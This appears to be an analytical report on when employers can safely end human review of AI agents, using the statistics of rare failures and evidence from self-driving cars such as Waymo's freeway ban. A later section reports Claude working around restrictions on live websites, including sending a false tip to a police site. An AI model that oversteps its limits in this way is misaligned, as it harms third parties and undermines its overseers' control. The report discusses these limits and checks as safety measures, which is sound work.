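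| Share of errors caught | If an error costs $1,000 | If an error costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 70 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 35% | 1 in 35 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |

Halving the share of errors that reviewers catch doubles the error rate at which review stops being worth its cost. This is a difference of only 0.3 of a nine, so review would end about four months earlier for an agent whose error rate falls tenfold every year. A moderate loss of attention therefore affects when review ends much less than whether an error costs $1,000 or $1 million.

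The effect is larger if reviewers' attention keeps fading as the agent improves. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors when 1% of tasks are wrong, and that this share halves each time the error rate falls tenfold. If each error costs $1 million, review would stop being worth its cost at about one error in 15,000 tasks instead of one in 70,000. At that point the reviewer would be catching only about 15% of errors.

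Review can thus stop being worth its cost because the reviewer has become ineffective, even though the agent is still dangerous. If an agent makes a $1 million error once in every 5,000 tasks, its errors cost an average of $200 per task. A $10 check that catches 5% of them saves only $10, so the company loses nothing by dropping it. A check that caught 70% would save $140 per task and be worth buying even at $100. If no such check is available, and the agent saves the company less than $200 per task, the company would do better not to give it the work.

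## Whether rare failures can be ruled out before the supervisor leaves

Under the break-even rule, an employer can stop reviewing an agent's work once its error rate is low enough, but measuring that rate is hard when errors are rare. If the limit is one error in 70,000 tasks, an agent with ten times that error rate still has about an 87% chance of completing all of its next 1,000 tasks without an error.

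### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails each task with probability *p*, and its failures are independent. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, an employer who sees a clean record can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is lower than *p*. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the number of clean tasks needed:

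n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

After *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Clean tasks in a row | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 210,000 | 1 in 70,000 |

Proving each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, takes ten times as many tasks without a failure. An agent that does 100 tasks a day would need almost six years to complete 210,000 tasks, and checking them all at $10 each would cost $2.1 million.

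These numbers are minimums because they apply only if the agent never fails. If it fails once, the employer needs about 4,700 tasks to show 99.9% reliability instead of 3,000. An agent also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often will still have at least one failure about a quarter of the time.

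A record can also look clean because a reviewer missed the failures. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the employer needs about 4,300 apparently clean tasks instead of 3,000. If they catch only 5%, as some baggage screeners have, the employer needs 60,000.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to cars. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google then had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles.

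Measuring the cars' death rate would take much longer than showing that it is below the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were as deadly as human drivers, a company would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate their death rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before the public uses it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

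California requires 50,000 test miles before a company removes the safety driver. Even if a car drove all of them without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than once every 17,000 miles. RAND calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, 5,500 times as far, to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

### Why METR stops at 80%

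The same arithmetic limits tests of AI agents. METR's enlarged set has 228 tasks, so an agent that completed them all would have shown only that it fails less than 1.3% of the time. Running each task six times adds little evidence, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

According to METR, a 99% horizon requires many very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. If three of the 228 tasks had faulty marking, a perfect agent would score 98.7%, and METR would wrongly conclude that it had not reached 99%. In τ-bench, 24 of the original 50 tasks were bad, so faults like this are common enough to matter.

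An employer has an advantage over METR here, because an agent in daily use can process 3,000 real invoices in a few weeks. But a person has to check them, so the employer must pay for a lot of review before it can prove that review is no longer needed.

### What Waymo has shown without a driver

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 without waiting to reach RAND's 275 million miles. Its cars covered only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix that year. Most of the evidence that they are safe has come since the safety drivers left.

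Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's figures, they were in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. The reduction was 90% after 127 million miles (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), 92% after 170 million (Waymo) and 94% after 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

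Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, using crash reports the company must file with the federal road-safety regulator. They counted every crash in which the car hit another road user or object, or was hit by one, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, they gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. They published the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

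The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Even 85% would be a large reduction, but the apparent improvement since 2025 could be luck. The count could also rise, because Waymo doesn't count a crash as serious until it has the police report.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to compare crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers alone.

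An outside study found a smaller but still substantial difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurers' institute IIHS, reports 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there were few crashes to count, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind these figures, found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind. That is what one would expect if the software rarely causes crashes but is less able to prevent those caused by other drivers.

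Understanding AI examined Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months up to mid-2025. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

None of this settles the question about deaths. Waymo has now driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND assumed no deaths over that distance and used the death rate for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths separately. Its miles also come from many versions of the software. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so a single version would need about 16 months to cover RAND's distance, and Waymo is likely to replace it before then.

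### Koopman's heavy tail

Engineers might not need such proof if each failure they fixed brought the car measurably closer to safety. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, has argued since 2018 that whether it does depends on how many kinds of failure there are. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) describes a hypothetical car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and whose makers test it for a billion miles and fix every surprise they see.

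If there are *K* equally common kinds of surprise, each occurs once every *K* million miles. The share that never turns up during the test, and so remains afterwards, is e^(−1,000/K). Koopman gave the cases in the top and bottom rows, and the other rows come from the same formula.

| Kinds of surprise | Share of kinds seen in the test | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.99% | 22 billion |
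| 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |

If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the testers see each one about ten times and the car becomes almost perfectly safe. If there are 100,000, the same amount of work lets them fix about 1,000 faults and make the car 1% safer. Statisticians call the second case a heavy tail, because the rare kinds together make up most of the danger.

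The testers can tell which situation they are in by looking for repeats. They will see about 1,000 surprises either way, but nearly all will be repeats if there are only 100 kinds, and nearly all will be new if there are 100,000. A standard rule of thumb is that the chance of the next failure being of an unknown kind roughly equals the share of past failures whose kind has appeared only once. An employer could apply this to a log of reviewers' corrections. If 30 of the last 100 corrections were for kinds of error that appeared only once, about 30% of the agent's remaining errors are probably of kinds that nobody has seen.

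Koopman restated the argument in a harsher form in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). He now thinks many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should wait for them and then drive on. If the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. A bigger fleet in more cities will meet more of these combinations. He also doubts that retraining always works, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. He thinks handling enough rare cases to do without remote assistants is "easily a decade away", if companies can do it at all.

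The 2018 calculation is weakest in assuming that fixing one kind of surprise doesn't help with the others, which may not hold for models with general knowledge. Waymo's crash record also shows that a car can be much safer than human drivers while some rare surprises remain unfixed. People face rare surprises too, as Koopman acknowledges, and they cope by slowing down when something looks odd. His argument gives more reason to expect slow progress from here than to think today's cars are dangerous.

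### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service is a useful test of the argument because the company failed, fixed the problem and returned. Waymo had tested on freeways for years before it opened the service to passengers in November 2025. Police1 reported that riders could then travel 45 miles down US 101, from San Francisco's City Hall to San Jose's airport.

In May 2026 several Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described a car that ran through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police, and who wrote, "These are not ready for highways." Waymo stopped its freeway rides nationwide and recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update to help them handle construction and emergency closures better. *Waymos are starting to run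 on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return on 29 July.

The improvement lasted about 14 weeks, as far as public reports show. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into places where people were working.

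Waymo replied that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that Waymo was working with the state to resume service and had restricted freeway driving elsewhere while it evaluated its cars' performance. The ban remains until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

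These failures only partly fit the heavy-tail argument. Construction is one of the most common freeway hazards, and the cars made the same kind of mistake before and after the fix. Tech Brew (2026) made a similar point about school buses, which are too common to count as rare cases. Both examples are better evidence for Koopman's other claim, that retraining may not fix a known fault. The car that tried to pass the police is closer to a rare case, since few drivers meet a rolling roadblock in a normal month.

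The number of kinds of failure also depends on how an engineer groups them. Every road closure has its own arrangement of cones, trucks and lights, so closures could count as one kind or thousands. Koopman's current definition makes the argument even harder to test, because under it no failure could count against the theory. He treats anything under-represented in a car's training data as an edge case, and says that a car without faulty equipment has by definition met one whenever it errs.

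The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's safety record, as some people thought, because the two cover different roads. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. Even a billion miles of clear freeway would provide little evidence of how Waymo's cars handle closures. To show that they handle 99.9% of closures correctly, Waymo would need them to get through about 3,000 closures without a mistake.

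### Evidence other than a clean record

If nobody can collect enough clean miles in advance, companies have to base the decision on other evidence. Waymo uses a safety case, a written argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, backed by tests of its hardware, software and operations. One such test used reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

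Simulations like this let engineers study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. But people caused the Chandler crashes, so engineers can learn little from them about mistakes that only software makes, such as following a line of cones into a work site.

Koopman's 2018 slides describe a design that avoids part of the problem. One program, the "doer", does the complicated work and may be unreliable. A second, much simpler program, the "checker", stops the system whenever it leaves a region that engineers have marked as safe. The engineers then need to prove only that the checker works, which they can often do with ordinary software methods.

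An employer can do something similar with an agent. A programmer can read a short program that refuses any payment above $500 or to a new bank account, and can test every branch, so the program does not need 210,000 clean runs. The agent may still make thousands of mistakes, but none of them can be a $100,000 transfer to a stranger. This works for harms that a simple rule can describe. Nobody can write a short program that recognises a tactless letter or a subtly wrong contract, and on the freeway the checker would have to recognise a construction zone, which the cars failed to do.

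*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) proposes that cars also detect when they have met something new, so that they can stay safe without understanding it. This ability would help agents too, but the reliability tests on GAIA found that it had not improved.

### Permission for one kind of work at a time

Each California permit covers particular roads and conditions and doesn't certify a car as safe in general. The DMV approved a larger driverless area for Waymo in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a map filed with the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC. The DMV says that since April 2026 it can also limit a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars drive.

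Permission to drive without a safety driver can be withdrawn for one kind of road and kept for others. After the November order, Waymo's cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets. They also still drove on freeways, but with specialists at the wheel again as safety drivers, as Nusca (2026) reported in *What California regulators want from Waymo*.

In 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, California revoked the company's permits to carry the public and to test without a person aboard, according to the California State Assembly. Cruise had driven 2.6 million test miles without a disengagement that year, which by the 3/*n* rule puts its disengagement rate below one in 870,000 miles. That bound was correct, but disengagements were the wrong measure for ruling out serious failures.

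A company can bring back a supervisor even when nothing has failed, as Aurora did with its observer in 2025 at the truck maker's request. An office might likewise resume human review of its AI agents because an insurer or a large customer asks for it.

An employer who ends review of an agent's work one kind of task at a time needs separate evidence for each kind. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 3,000 clean runs per kind, or 30,000 for ten kinds. If the employer spread 3,000 clean runs evenly over the ten, the 300 runs for each would rule out only failure rates above 1%, and the employer could easily miss a bad fault in one of them.

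The employer also needs people who can return to supervising. Waymo could put specialists at the wheel within days because it still employed them for testing. A company that has dismissed its reviewers, or whose reviewers have not read a contract for two years, would have to stop the work instead.

The standard for restoring permission may be higher than the standard for first granting it. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nusca that people expect robots to be better than humans, and that the cars have to be "magnitudes safer". Showing that they are even ten times safer would raise RAND's figure from 275 million miles to 2.75 billion.

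### Claude on real websites

AI agents have already had a withdrawal of this kind. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites, both in tests and in the company's own work. Some of the sites belonged to the US government. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

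Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's freeway pause, this removed one setting in which the system had gone wrong and left the others unchanged. Anthropic made the decision itself, whereas a regulator had to order Waymo off California's freeways.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of the incidents, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to find and report it. When a car drives through a line of cones, people see it and usually somebody films it, but a false entry in a web form looks like any other entry. An employer could therefore record thousands of runs as clean when they were not.

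Claude's habit of working around restrictions also matters for anyone who plans to limit an agent to certain tasks. An instruction to stay off live websites works only if the agent follows it, whereas removing its connection to them doesn't depend on the agent. Koopman's separate checker has the same advantage.

### Copies that fail together

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same closure. One of three human drivers might have noticed the cones, but the cars had the same software, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others. The San Francisco power cut likewise stalled hundreds of Waymo cars at once, as described by Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*

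Shared faults also undermine the 3/*n* rule, which assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each does one task a day. Every copy succeeds except on one day in 1,000, when something unusual happens, such as a bank changing its file format, and they all fail. The average failure rate is one in 1,000.

The company tries the agents for 100 days. There is a 90% chance that the unusual day doesn't come, and the company then has 100,000 tasks without a failure. The rule of three seems to show that fewer than three tasks in 100,000 fail, but the true rate is 33 times as high. The company has 100 independent trials, one for each day, and they show only that fewer than 3% of days are bad.

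Most failures lie between fully shared and fully independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.01, the 100,000 tasks provide about as much evidence as 9,100 independent ones. Running more copies for a few days is therefore a poor substitute for running fewer copies for a year, because new formats, holidays, outages and changes in the law appear only over time.

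The number of failures that happen at once also matters. If a thousand clerks each make one mistake every 1,000 days, there is about one mistake a day, which a colleague can quickly correct. A thousand identical agents with the same average make no mistakes for years and then 1,000 in a day. The company needs enough people to repair all of them at once, and customers may suffer while they wait.

The same uniformity makes repairs much faster, because a fix for one car's mistake can be applied to every car in the fleet. When Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, it changed their software instead of having to retrain thousands of drivers.

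But a bad repair spreads just as quickly, and every repair creates a new version with no track record. Companies can limit the damage by giving a new version to a few copies first. If a company's agents do 100,000 tasks a day and the new version handles 1% of them, a fault with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in each task has a 95% chance of appearing within three days. A three-day trial at any other time of year will miss a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year, and that fault will then be in every copy.
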